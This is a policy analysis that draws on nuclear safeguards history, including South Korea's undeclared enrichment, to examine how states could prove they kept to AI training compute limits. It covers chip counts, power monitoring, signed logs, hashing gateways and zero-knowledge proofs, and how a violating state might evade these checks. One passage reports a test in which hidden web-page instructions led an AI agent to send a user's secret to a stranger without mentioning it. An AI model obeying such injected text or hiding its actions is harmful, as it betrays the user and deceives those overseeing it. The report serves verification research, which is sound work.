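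Brazil has given its reasons publicly. It opposes turning a voluntary measure into the standard for safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace. It also wants nuclear-powered submarines, so it has military secrets to protect that are unrelated to a bomb. ABACC also gives observers other evidence about Brazil. Egypt has long objected to accepting more obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT. A violator could give any of these reasons, but Brazil and Egypt have held their positions openly for years, so their continued refusal provides little new evidence of cheating.

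South Africa takes the opposite view from Brazil. It wants every state to adopt the protocol, although it agrees that adoption is voluntary.

Syria's refusal is more worrying because the IAEA has unanswered questions about its past nuclear activities. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6(c)* (2026) urged Syria to adopt the protocol "to rebuild confidence". So governments still expect adoption to reassure them, at least when the state has something specific to clear up and inspectors know what to ask.

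### South Korea's old experiments

South Korea signed the protocol in June 1999. Seven months later, scientists at the state-run Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute began using lasers to enrich uranium without telling the IAEA. They made about 0.2 grams of uranium enriched to 10 percent on average and 77 percent at most. The protocol came into force in February 2004, and South Korea reported the work that August in its first declaration, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes.

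The government said it learned of the enrichment only in June. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the laboratory had not told the science ministry until then, apparently because it thought it could conceal such a small amount. So when South Korea signed the protocol, its government may not have known what its scientists would have to declare.

South Korea had refused IAEA requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. It let inspectors in after the protocol took effect, but would not let them take samples before it submitted its declaration, and still maintained that the laser enrichment research involved no nuclear material. An observer who took the refusals as a sign that South Korea was hiding something would have been right, but the IAEA's later findings did not point to a bomb programme.

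The investigation turned up other undeclared work, some of it more than 20 years old.

| Work | Date | Amount | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–81 | A very small quantity, enriched to 0.72% | It asked about published information |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the fuel | Its samples contained traces |
| Production of natural uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | South Korea described it during the 2004 inspections |
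| Laser enrichment | 2000 | About 0.2 g | South Korea declared it under the protocol |

Not all of these discoveries came from the protocol. Inspectors had found particles containing plutonium in 1997, but the IAEA was cautious because the sampling method was still fairly new. The IAEA raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not admit to separating plutonium until March 2004, after more samples had confirmed the finding. South Korea had also misled the IAEA in 1983 by reporting that it had discarded the fuel without irradiating it.

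Some of South Korea's account was impossible to check. The country had dismantled the uranium metal laboratories in 1994, and officials said that no operating records remained from the plutonium experiment. Uranium samples supposedly from a former coal mine turned out to be depleted uranium, which does not occur naturally. South Korea sent the IAEA more information about the samples in November, which the agency was still assessing when it reported to its board.

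South Korea's laser experiments produced very little enriched uranium. One South African bomb contained roughly 275,000 times as much, at a much higher average enrichment. In its conclusion of 26 November 2004 (IAEA 2004), the board called South Korea's failure to report the work a matter of "serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. It also welcomed South Korea's cooperation and said the case demonstrated the usefulness of the protocol. The board did not refer South Korea to the Security Council.

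Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that the board was much harsher with Iran than with South Korea over similar failures, even though Iran had not then enriched uranium to a level that suggested weapons. The reporting failures were comparable, but the board had good reason to treat Iran more severely, because Iran was building a plant that could eventually have supplied a weapons programme, while South Korea's enrichment was a laboratory experiment.

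Still, the affair was a burden for South Korea. Inspectors came three times in just over two months, interviewed its scientists and sealed its equipment. The Japan Times Weekly (2004) reported that the affair embarrassed the government by putting the country on the same list as North Korea and Iran.

The illustrative model shows why the size of this penalty matters. Suppose a state has no weapons programme but a long history of nuclear research, so wider reporting has a 40 percent chance of revealing something it should have declared. If other governments punish any such discovery with a loss of 20, the state expects to lose 4 by opening up, so it stays closed. If the penalty is 5, it expects to gain 2, so it opens. At that penalty, a violator with a 60 percent chance of exposure still expects to lose 1. If the penalty falls to 2, the violator expects to gain 0.8 by opening, and other governments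 can no longer use openness to tell the two states apart.

Governments can avoid this problem by punishing a weapons programme heavily and an old laboratory experiment lightly. This works only if inspectors can tell the two apart and states know in advance how each will be treated. If a country believes the board was lenient because South Korea was an American ally, rather than because the amounts were small, it cannot count on the same treatment when its own scientists' old experiments come out.

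The damage to South Korea did not last. The IAEA later drew the broader conclusion for the country, and in November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there, the two activities that had caused the trouble in 2004.

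## What would a state have to show to prove restraint in AI training?

South Korea's 1982 plutonium experiment left particles that inspectors found 15 years later. A forbidden AI training run would leave no such residue. It would produce a model file that someone could copy or hide, and the chips could then return to permitted work. To prove restraint, a state therefore has to account for its chips while they are running.

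The state also needs an exact claim to prove. Suppose it has promised that no training run of more than 10^26 operations will take place on its territory or under its control. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so finishing a run of that size in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. That speed is about a fifth of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Analysts use the H100 as a unit for comparing chips, so a data center with 1,000 "H100-equivalents" has the peak computing power of 1,000 H100s.

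The words "under its control" matter because companies can rent chips abroad. American export rules generally let Chinese customers do this, according to the research group Epoch AI (*Diversion and resale*, 2026). A state can open its own data centers to inspection, but it needs foreign cloud providers to show what its companies ran on rented chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a weaker promise, under which the United States and China could each carry out large runs if they declared them and let the other monitor them. Even that would depend on help from other countries with many chips.

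As in a nuclear case, the state's declaration has to be both correct and complete. The state must show that its declared data centers did the work it says they did, that none of this work exceeded the threshold, that they did no other large job, and that no undeclared chips could have done one. Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a violator will try to get around whichever of these four checks is weakest. It could also split the job evenly between 16,000 hidden chips and declared ones, so inspectors would have to look for violations half the size of the one they fear.

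### What outsiders can see without help

A large data center is hard to hide because it produces so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts recognise one in satellite images from its cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the computers use. They then estimate the number of chips from the power and the kind of chip the owner was probably buying at the time. Public information about these sites is often incomplete, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so analysts can also use the images to check what companies say.

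Epoch AI has used such images to trace the growth of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, since builders began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first working building to June 2025, when coloured smears in an image showed that its cooling fans were turning. In March 2026 another building had cooling towers, but the analysts judged that it was not yet fully working because no vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by August, which brought the site to an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts this at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

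These estimates show a site's capacity, but not how it was used. At the speed assumed above, Horinger could finish the forbidden run in 36 days. Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, could finish it in less than three days. Outsiders often cannot tell who is using the chips either, because AI developers rent capacity under secret agreements.

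The errors in power estimates are also large compared with the power a single run needs. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so Horinger's estimated 170 megawatts could plausibly be from about 120 to 240. The forbidden run would need only about 67 megawatts there. Analysts can also misidentify equipment, as they did when they mistook the condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

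Smaller sites are easier to miss. On the newer chips in Colossus 2, the run would need only about 27 megawatts, and Epoch AI says that its database may be missing many data centers below 100 megawatts. Some designs also have no obvious cooling equipment outside. The database covers 96 data centers, mostly in the United States, with an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power (the range is 30 to 79 percent). Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so they presumably miss less. But a state that relied on satellites to prove its innocence would still be asking other governments to assume that they had not missed anything.

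### Counting the chips

A state could help show restraint by handing over records of every AI chip it had made or bought, including each chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of the chips. They could also compare each building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, and install tamper-evident cameras to record any chips being removed.

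Suppose the state declares two million chips. A training run that needs 32,000 chips would use 1.6 percent of them, so an inventory with an error above 1.6 percent cannot rule out a hidden run.

Checking the declared chips is fairly easy. If a violator had moved 32,000 of them to a secret site, inspectors who checked 186 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But a compliant state will also have some chips missing, because they are away for repair or wrongly recorded. If that is true of one in 200, the same inspection has a 61 percent chance of finding at least one missing, so treating a single missing chip as evidence of cheating would produce far too many false alarms. A sample of 2,000 largely solves this problem, because about 10 chips would be missing in the compliant state and about 42 in a violator with the same share missing for innocent reasons.

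A sample drawn from the state's list can't include a chip that the state left off, however large the sample is. To find those chips, inspectors have to compare the list with other people's records, as they did with Libya's uranium suppliers. In a recent commercial case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's smuggling study. Nobody has publicly proved where the missing 50,000 went. Epoch AI estimates that they amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three forbidden runs at once.

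National totals are much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. Its central estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. The gap between the low and high estimates is enough for about 40 forbidden runs. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to know how China uses its chips, the United States needs something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

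Even an honest government might not know how many chips it has. Chinese dealers have sold smuggled chips in lots of two or three hundred, and such sales are legal in China. The government could promise full disclosure and learn later that someone had left something out, as South Korea's science ministry did.

A margin of 1.6 percent may also be too generous. A violator that took a year instead of 90 days would need only about 8,000 chips, or 0.4 percent of the stock. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the same run will require a shrinking share of the total. A higher limit would let the state legally train much larger models, but it would be easier to check because a run of 10^27 operations in 90 days would take 16 percent of the two million chips.

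Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the IAEA's methods one at a time as possible guides for AI. The chip inventory is the counterpart of the material balance in South Africa, and it is simpler in one way, because inspectors can count chips by serial number but had to measure the uranium. But inspectors would have to notice a smaller missing share. The forbidden run needs only a sixtieth of the chips, while one South African bomb contained about a seventh of all the highly enriched uranium the country had made. Uranium also stays missing while it is in a hidden bomb, whereas a violator could borrow 32,000 chips for three months and return them before the next count. Inspectors would therefore need to know where the chips were the whole time.

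### Accounting for what the chips did

Even a perfect inventory of chips does not show what they were doing. Power meters can help by showing how many chips were busy and for how long. Inspectors can compare that usage with the time the declared work should have taken.

Suppose a data center kept 100,000 chips busy for 90 days, but its declared work should have needed only 68,000. The other 32,000 may have been used for a forbidden training run, or the declared work may have run on slow code. Baker and colleagues note that real work can use anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of a chip's theoretical speed. If inspectors assume that all work is efficient, a violator can hide little computation, but a compliant state with inefficient code will look guilty. Inspectors could help the state make its code more efficient, or compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern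 expected from the declared job, although a violator might be able to imitate that pattern.

In this example the hidden run uses 32 percent of the data center's capacity, which even rough measurements should reveal. If a violator spread the run over twenty data centers of the same size, it would use only 1.6 percent of each and could be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

Whether a violator can carry out a large training run depends partly on how its chips are connected. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, so developers have usually put them close together with very fast connections. A large run would be difficult if no well-connected group of chips were big enough for it and the links between groups were slow. A state could let inspectors check this by examining its cables and network plans.

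This evidence weakens as developers get better at training across distant sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume the worst case, in which spreading a training run across sites loses almost no efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. They could also use network taps to record a sample of the data passing between chips, and look for traffic that the declared work does not explain.

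The state could also provide a log of each job. For a training run, this would include the code, the data and snapshots of the model at intervals. Inspectors would examine these through a system that prevented them from taking copies. They could then calculate the size of the run using a common rule of thumb, which is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or fragment of text) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the limit. Ideally the chips would sign the logs, so that nobody could alter or delete an entry unnoticed.

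A violator would leave the forbidden run out of its logs and would have to account for the chip time some other way. It might list the same job twice or report calculations that never took place. Inspectors could test for this by choosing random intervals between snapshots, rerunning them on chips they trust, and checking that the results nearly match. If 5 percent of the intervals were false, 60 such checks would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false one.

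A cleverer violator could forge a record that passes these checks. For example, its code might copy the finished model from a file disguised as training data instead of calculating it. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring random starting values and a random data order that the state cannot choose. They can also check whether each snapshot does better than expected on the data it has supposedly just learned from. Random starting values also stop a violator from declaring one long run as two short ones, with the second secretly continuing the first.

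Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments. A random data order does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common when training models to reason. Such a run is also harder to repeat exactly, because small differences between chips can change what the model writes and therefore what it learns from next.

### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues think that methods that rely on people are the quickest to set up. A large training run has usually involved hundreds of employees. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff should regularly visit an office run by the inspectors, each for the same length of time, so that employers cannot tell who has reported something. But AI now does much of the programming and research at leading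 developers, so fewer people may need to know about a secret run.

The table summarises their 2025 assessment of each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing and staff interviews | Could start with little preparation | A small, loyal group might keep the secret |
| Chip records and location checks | Need little new technology | Tracing chips already sold |
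| Power measurements | Basic meters exist, but the method is unfinished | Converting power use into a reliable count of operations |
| Network taps | Need development | The most thorough versions require redesigned hardware |
| Re-running samples | Tested in limited experiments | Detecting forged records |
| Logs signed by the chips | Limited versions exist | Current security features are probably breakable |

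If the security features in existing chips cannot be repaired, the state might have to replace the chips. Replacing two million would cost $60 billion at $30,000 per chip, the figure Baker and colleagues use for a similar estimate. Separate monitoring devices would avoid this expense, but a state might need one for nearly every chip to keep the errors small.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. One of their schemes would install specialised monitoring hardware in data centers and analyse the results in a new, separate data center that both sides had checked. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack remained optimistic that new tools could make AI rules credible.

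How soon this happens depends on whether governments pay for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes committed support from political leaders. Early funding was small. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main approaches to monitoring hardware, and another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for related work. By comparison, Horinger alone has cost an estimated $6.4 billion.

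For now, a state could offer chip records, site visits, basic power data and staff interviews. Together these could make a large secret data center risky to build. They would be much less effective against a training run spread thinly across declared sites, because inspectors would still have to trust the state's account of most of what its chips had computed.

### What a count of operations leaves out

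A state could prove that it had kept to the limit and still have trained a model that the limit was supposed to prevent, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that once took 10^26 operations will take 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, and 4,000 chips could train it in 90 days. Other governments would then have little reason to feel safer, even if inspectors correctly confirmed that the state had stayed within the limit.

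Governments could lower the limit as training became more efficient, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller runs. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can work indefinitely, but they think verification can give governments time to understand the most advanced models and prepare defences before others can build such models cheaply. Daley similarly treats a large run as a warning sign, not a measure of what a model can do.

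Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and giving them more computation for this can also improve their answers without another training run. A state with two million chips could train a model just below the limit, then run many copies of it or give each copy more time per problem, and its claim about training would still be true. To reassure other governments, it would need to make a separate promise about how it used its models and provide evidence that it was keeping it.

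A record of past computation does not show what a state intends to do next. Libya shipped its centrifuges away, but a state that keeps its chips can change its mind at any time. A data center the size of Colossus 2 could exceed the training limit in less than three days, so monthly inspectors would usually arrive after the state had finished the model and copied it elsewhere.

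## What would openness about AI training cost and reveal?

A large data center could finish a forbidden training run between monthly visits, so inspectors would need continuous records of what its chips were doing. Keeping these records takes money and computing time, and a rival could learn far more from them than whether the state had kept to the limit.

In the earlier illustrative model, a cost does little to distinguish compliant states from violators if both bear it equally, and it makes them harder to distinguish if it falls more heavily on compliant states.

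### Who would pay, and would a violator pay more?

Cloud operators would pay for sensors, cameras and guards, and developers would lose computing time. A violator would bear the same burdens and also have to disguise its forbidden run. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests several ways to do this, such as slowing the chips down or mixing training steps with decoy work. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run that keeps 32,000 chips busy for 90 days costs about $138 million. Spending half of the chips' time on decoys would double that. Only violators bear this extra expense, though a government that badly wanted the model would probably pay it.

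Trade secrets belong mainly to developers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model), algorithms and data among the industry's most sensitive information. A competitor could also learn from a log of jobs how a developer divides its chips between experiments and large runs. Exposing these secrets would hurt a violator about as much as a compliant state. But the developer loses the secrets while its government gets the credit for being open, so the government may have to compensate the developer or compel it to cooperate. Cloud operators could also lose business, because customers with secrets to protect may move to an unmonitored provider.

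Losing the model itself would be worse. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The developer would lose its investment, its government might lose a lead over a rival, and other people might suffer if the thief misused the model. In early 2026 the American developer Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it could help attackers break into computers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. Theft would defeat the purpose of withholding a model. A violator has more to lose than a compliant state only if the monitoring equipment could also reach the violator's forbidden model.

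Openness would expose governments' military and intelligence work. Daley points out that a single cluster may serve researchers, commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. A compliant state that mixes this work on the same chips could lose more by opening up than a violator that keeps its military computing elsewhere. In the illustrative model, suppose the harm from opening is 9 for such a compliant state and only 2 for the violator. If inspections expose just 10 percent of violators, the compliant state loses 0.5 overall by opening, so it stays closed. The violator gains 5 and opens, so other governments would trust it instead of the compliant state.

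Inspections could also help an enemy choose targets. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which summarises a talk by Vaynman, warns that monitoring information can reveal "other capabilities or targets". Satellites already show where most very large data centers are. Inspections could also reveal which buildings matter most, how much spare capacity the country has, and which substation or cooling plant would be the most damaging to lose. This information would be about as dangerous to a compliant state as to a violator.

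### A budget for 100,000 chips

At $2 per chip-hour, running 100,000 chips for a year costs about $1.75 billion. Monitoring that slows the chips by 2 percent wastes about $35 million of that.

The Horinger data center in China provides a check on the assumed price. It has 81,000 H100-equivalents, its computers draw 170 megawatts, and its estimated cost is $6.4 billion. If that cost is spread over five years and electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, each H100-equivalent costs about $1.95 an hour.

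The equipment is harder to price because nobody has built a full monitoring system. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept monitoring equipment only if it costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. At $30,000 a chip, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion. The table uses the 1 percent goal and spreads the expense over five years. The staffing and sampling figures are invented.

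| Expense | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Slower computing | 2% of chip time | $35 million |
| Monitoring equipment | 1% of the cost of the chips | $6 million |
| Repeating samples of the work | 1% of chip time | $18 million |
| Inspectors and guards | 50 people at $300,000 each | $15 million |
| Total | | $74 million |

The total is about 4 percent of the computing cost. If the equipment costs 10 percent of the chips' price instead, the total rises to $128 million, or 7 percent. These sums are large, but the delays are modest, since a 2 percent slowdown would add less than two days to a 90-day training run.

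A leak could cost much more. Suppose thieves copied the developer's best model and wiped out a six-month lead. The developer would have spent about $876 million on computing in those six months, not counting researchers' pay. If openness raised the annual chance of such a theft by about 8 percentage points, the expected loss would equal the whole monitoring budget. If the lead were worth $10 billion, an increase of less than one percentage point would do the same. A government that thought the lead could decide a war would value it even more.

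The decision to open up therefore depends mainly on the risk of leaks, and a state should be willing to pay for a slower but safer method. Doubling the slowdown from 2 to 4 percent costs another $35 million a year. That is worthwhile for the holder of a lead worth $10 billion if the slower method lowers the annual chance of losing it by more than about a third of a percentage point.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

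Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that the familiar problems of verification make one another worse in AI. A rival may be able to work out other things from the data a state provides to show compliance, a problem he calls collateral inference. A state that fears this will provide less data, which leaves other governments less certain that it is complying. Officials whose approval the agreement needs can then cite the uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the state more afraid of spying.

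Compliance data can reveal something about the work being done. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses ordinary readings from AI chips to tell training from other work, and cites earlier research that identified workloads from physical signals. Daley suggests that a series of compliance reports might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outages might reveal how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these clues with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. This is plausible, but Daley does not measure how much a rival would learn.

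How much information a state reveals depends heavily on the form of its report. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit, so a monthly answer about compliance provides no more than 12 bits a year. A power meter that records one of 256 levels every second could provide about 250 million. But a few bits can still do harm if the rival chooses the questions, because one bit is enough to reveal whether a particular building does military work.

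Daley's claim that fear of collateral inference would make states restrict access is harder to test, because no rivals have yet negotiated detailed inspections of AI. The history of arms control supports him, since Coe and Vaynman found that governments refused inspections for this reason. Daley adds that a state has to consider what future AI systems might find in data it hands over today. A state might therefore refuse to share records that nobody can yet interpret.

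This fear would be weaker if the records never left the country. Under Cankaya's proposal, the inspected state stores its own records, and any analysis takes place inside its data center. Inspectors could reanalyze old records with better software, but they would receive only an agreed answer. Better analysis could then improve detection more than it improves espionage. Daley's argument applies more strongly to satellite images and other information that the inspected state does not control.

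The effect of restricted access is easier to measure. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) estimates how much secret computing a machine could do without contradicting its power readings. If inspectors have only a power meter and the declared number format of the calculations, they cannot rule out hidden work equal to that of 1.16 machines, so the meter alone establishes almost nothing. With all the study's additional checks and assumptions, the figure falls to about 0.06. It is 0.34 in an example that allows for differences between the inspectors' chips and the monitored ones. According to the study, no verifier can do this today.

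If a 6 percent margin applied to all two million declared chips in the previous section's example, a state could hide the work of about 118,000 of them, enough for more than three forbidden runs at once. With a 34 percent margin, it could hide about 21 such runs. Daley is therefore right that restricting access to power data would leave serious doubt, although inspectors could reduce it with other evidence, such as chip records and repeated samples of the work.

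Daley uses the test-ban negotiations of early 1963 to show how doubt leads to further demands. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Neither number came from a technical calculation. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests. Opponents of a complete ban could also argue that a state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but whether it was practical depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and what else might give the test away.

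But governments do not always respond to doubt by demanding more access. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987 knowing that its inspections could miss some violations. Whether demands escalate depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose the monitoring state asks to see 10 more sites and the inspected state closes 5 others. The monitoring state then asks for 5 more, the inspected state closes 2 or 3, and the two eventually settle. If the inspected state instead closes 12 sites for every 10 requested, the gap grows until the talks fail. Daley gives good reasons to think that these reactions exist in AI, but not that they are strong enough to prevent an agreement.

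His proposals aim to weaken these reactions. He wants monitoring to have what he calls filterability: the answer about compliance can be separated from all other information, and the inspected state can check what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. He cites research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He notes that this success does not show that a whole monitoring system would withstand a hostile government. Such a government could ask many questions over time and combine the answers with its own intelligence.

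Daley also wants laboratories, chip makers and governments to start testing equipment together before they have a treaty to negotiate. Scientists did this before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but their work took two decades, and AI would need much shorter cycles.

### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

Harack is more hopeful that verification can work without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley considers it conjecture that such verification would work against a hostile state. The available methods differ in what they protect and how much they have been tested.

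Managed access is the oldest way to protect secrets during an inspection. Inspectors enter a site, but the host may cover equipment, switch off screens or restrict their route, as long as it finds another way to answer their questions. Brazil put screens around its centrifuges for the same reason. In a data center, inspectors might count chips and trace cables without seeing any customer's files.

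Managed access needs no new technology and hardly slows the chips. But inspectors remember the layout of a building they walk through, and covering something may make them curious about it. They also cannot see what a chip is calculating, so a visit can confirm an inventory much more easily than it can confirm a training log.

The risk of openness also depends on who receives the results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a member can request an inspection of any location in another member's territory. The draft would also give declarations, monitoring data and inspection results to separate American and Chinese verification efforts, which build on each country's intelligence services. This would let each government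 check the international body's work, but it would also pass any information revealed incidentally to the people best able to exploit it.

### Equipment that neither side has to trust

The two sides could use equipment that never shows inspectors any secrets, instead of asking them to ignore what they see. Nuclear scientists have tried this with warheads. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) tested an imaging system that checks an object while protecting sensitive details of its shape. It gave the right answer for one object that should have passed and one that should have failed.

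The host must be sure that the equipment is not secretly recording more than it should, and the inspectors must be sure that it is not rigged. This is very difficult with digital electronics, because nobody can yet fully inspect circuits with parts smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) uses simple analog circuits to avoid this problem. In a demonstration, the circuits distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium fake by timing neutrons, without revealing anything else about the isotopes.

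Simple circuits cannot check an AI training run, which involves enormous amounts of digital data. Cankaya thinks it would be a mistake to try to build a complex chip that two rival states both trust. Arms control researchers have worked on trusted electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An attacker can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical impurities in its silicon, which leaves the visible layout unchanged.

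His alternative lets each government use computers that only it trusts. Fibre-optic splitters copy the data passing between a group of servers and the outside world. A simple device turns each portion of the data into a hash, a short string that would change if anyone altered the data but that cannot in practice be used to recover it. Both governments receive the hashes, while the inspected state keeps the data.

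Later the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the state has to bring the matching data into a sealed computing room inside its own facility. Each side's computers repeat the declared work there and compare results, and only an agreed answer leaves the room. Both governments need to inspect only the simplest parts, such as the fused fibres that split the light.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar gateway. Both designs rely on guards and cameras to stop anyone from running a cable around the equipment. Cankaya believes that most components are already on sale and wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months. His design has not been built, and his cost figures are goals rather than measurements.

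Repeating the work is useful only if an honest repetition gives the same result. AI chips add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding and sometimes the output. A violator could blame a mismatch on rounding, or hide messages in the variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) largely solves the problem for inference (the use of a finished model). Its method reproduces outputs exactly across four types of Nvidia chip without slowing the original work, if inspectors know details such as the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. This should also help with training runs in which a model learns from its own answers, because generating those answers is inference.

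Even the hashing system could leak a little information. Cankaya explains that the inspectors' computer could deliberately produce a wrong result, which would block the release of an answer and so give its owners one bit. The two sides can agree how many faults to tolerate before they investigate. Ten faults a year would be a very slow way to steal a model, but enough to answer a few well-chosen questions. The timing of messages could reveal more, so the state can forward them at random times.

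Power sensors reveal less because their readings are coarse, which the AViD report describes as an advantage between rival countries. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, sensors recognised undisguised training in 94 to 100 percent of cases. The hardest case was LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to an existing model, when the operator mixed it with ordinary use. The initial detector caught 30 to 74 percent of those attempts, and an improved version with an extra rule caught 98 to 100 percent. The researchers set that rule so that it raised no false alarms on ordinary work in their data.

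These results come from small tests in which the researchers knew the tactics in advance and illustrated them with a model of 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a whole data center, where one large job runs alongside many small ones, but it uses simulated power readings. It also examines other kinds of work that can produce power readings similar to those of training. A compliant state could trigger a false alarm by doing such work.

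### Chips that sign a record of their work

Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which means they can encrypt data while they use it and sign a statement identifying the software they are running. The chip signs with a secret key stored inside it, so an outsider can check the statement without seeing the model or the data.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system built on this technology that either blocks outgoing data or records it before it leaves. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page tricked an AI agent into sending a user's secret to a stranger. The agent did not mention this in its answer, but the user could find it in the record afterwards. The researchers measured how much the system slowed small benchmarks and a realistic set of agent tasks. Training makes different demands on the chips, so the slowdown there could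 differ. In the budget above, every 0.5 percent of chip time lost would cost about $9 million a year.

According to the AViD report, current versions are generally unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models. They also provide limited protection against an attacker who can open the machine, which a government can do in its own data centers. And both sides have to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys. China and the United States would each have reason to doubt chips from the other country's companies.

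Secure hardware could also run an AI auditor. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI system reads confidential material inside the hardware and answers true-or-false questions about it. A cap on the number of questions limits the leak to about 80 bits per session. At that rate, copying the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters would take 100 billion sessions. But 80 bits are enough to find out which of 80 data centers do military work, so the two sides would need to agree on the questions as well as their number. The auditor can also make mistakes. One version sends some of the data to an outside AI company to use a more capable model.

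### Proof without disclosure

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can in principle prove a statement about a training run without showing anyone the model or the data. The developer first publishes a commitment, which locks in the model and data without revealing them. It then computes a short proof that an auditor can check without repeating the training. If the statement is false, the developer has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines secrecy to mean that the proof reveals nothing about the hidden data except that the statement is true.

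The developer has to prove the right statement. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced an answer, proofs that each training step followed the declared procedure, and proofs that training had some other property. An auditor can choose some inputs and ask for proof that the finished model reaches a stated score on them. The work needed to produce that proof does not depend on how long training took, but for the same reason the proof does not show how much computation training used. To let an auditor verify a compute threshold, the developer would have to prove the training steps. Software can combine those proofs into one certificate for the whole run.

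No certificate can show that a state did not do another training run on other chips, so inspectors would still have to count the chips and account for when and how they were used.

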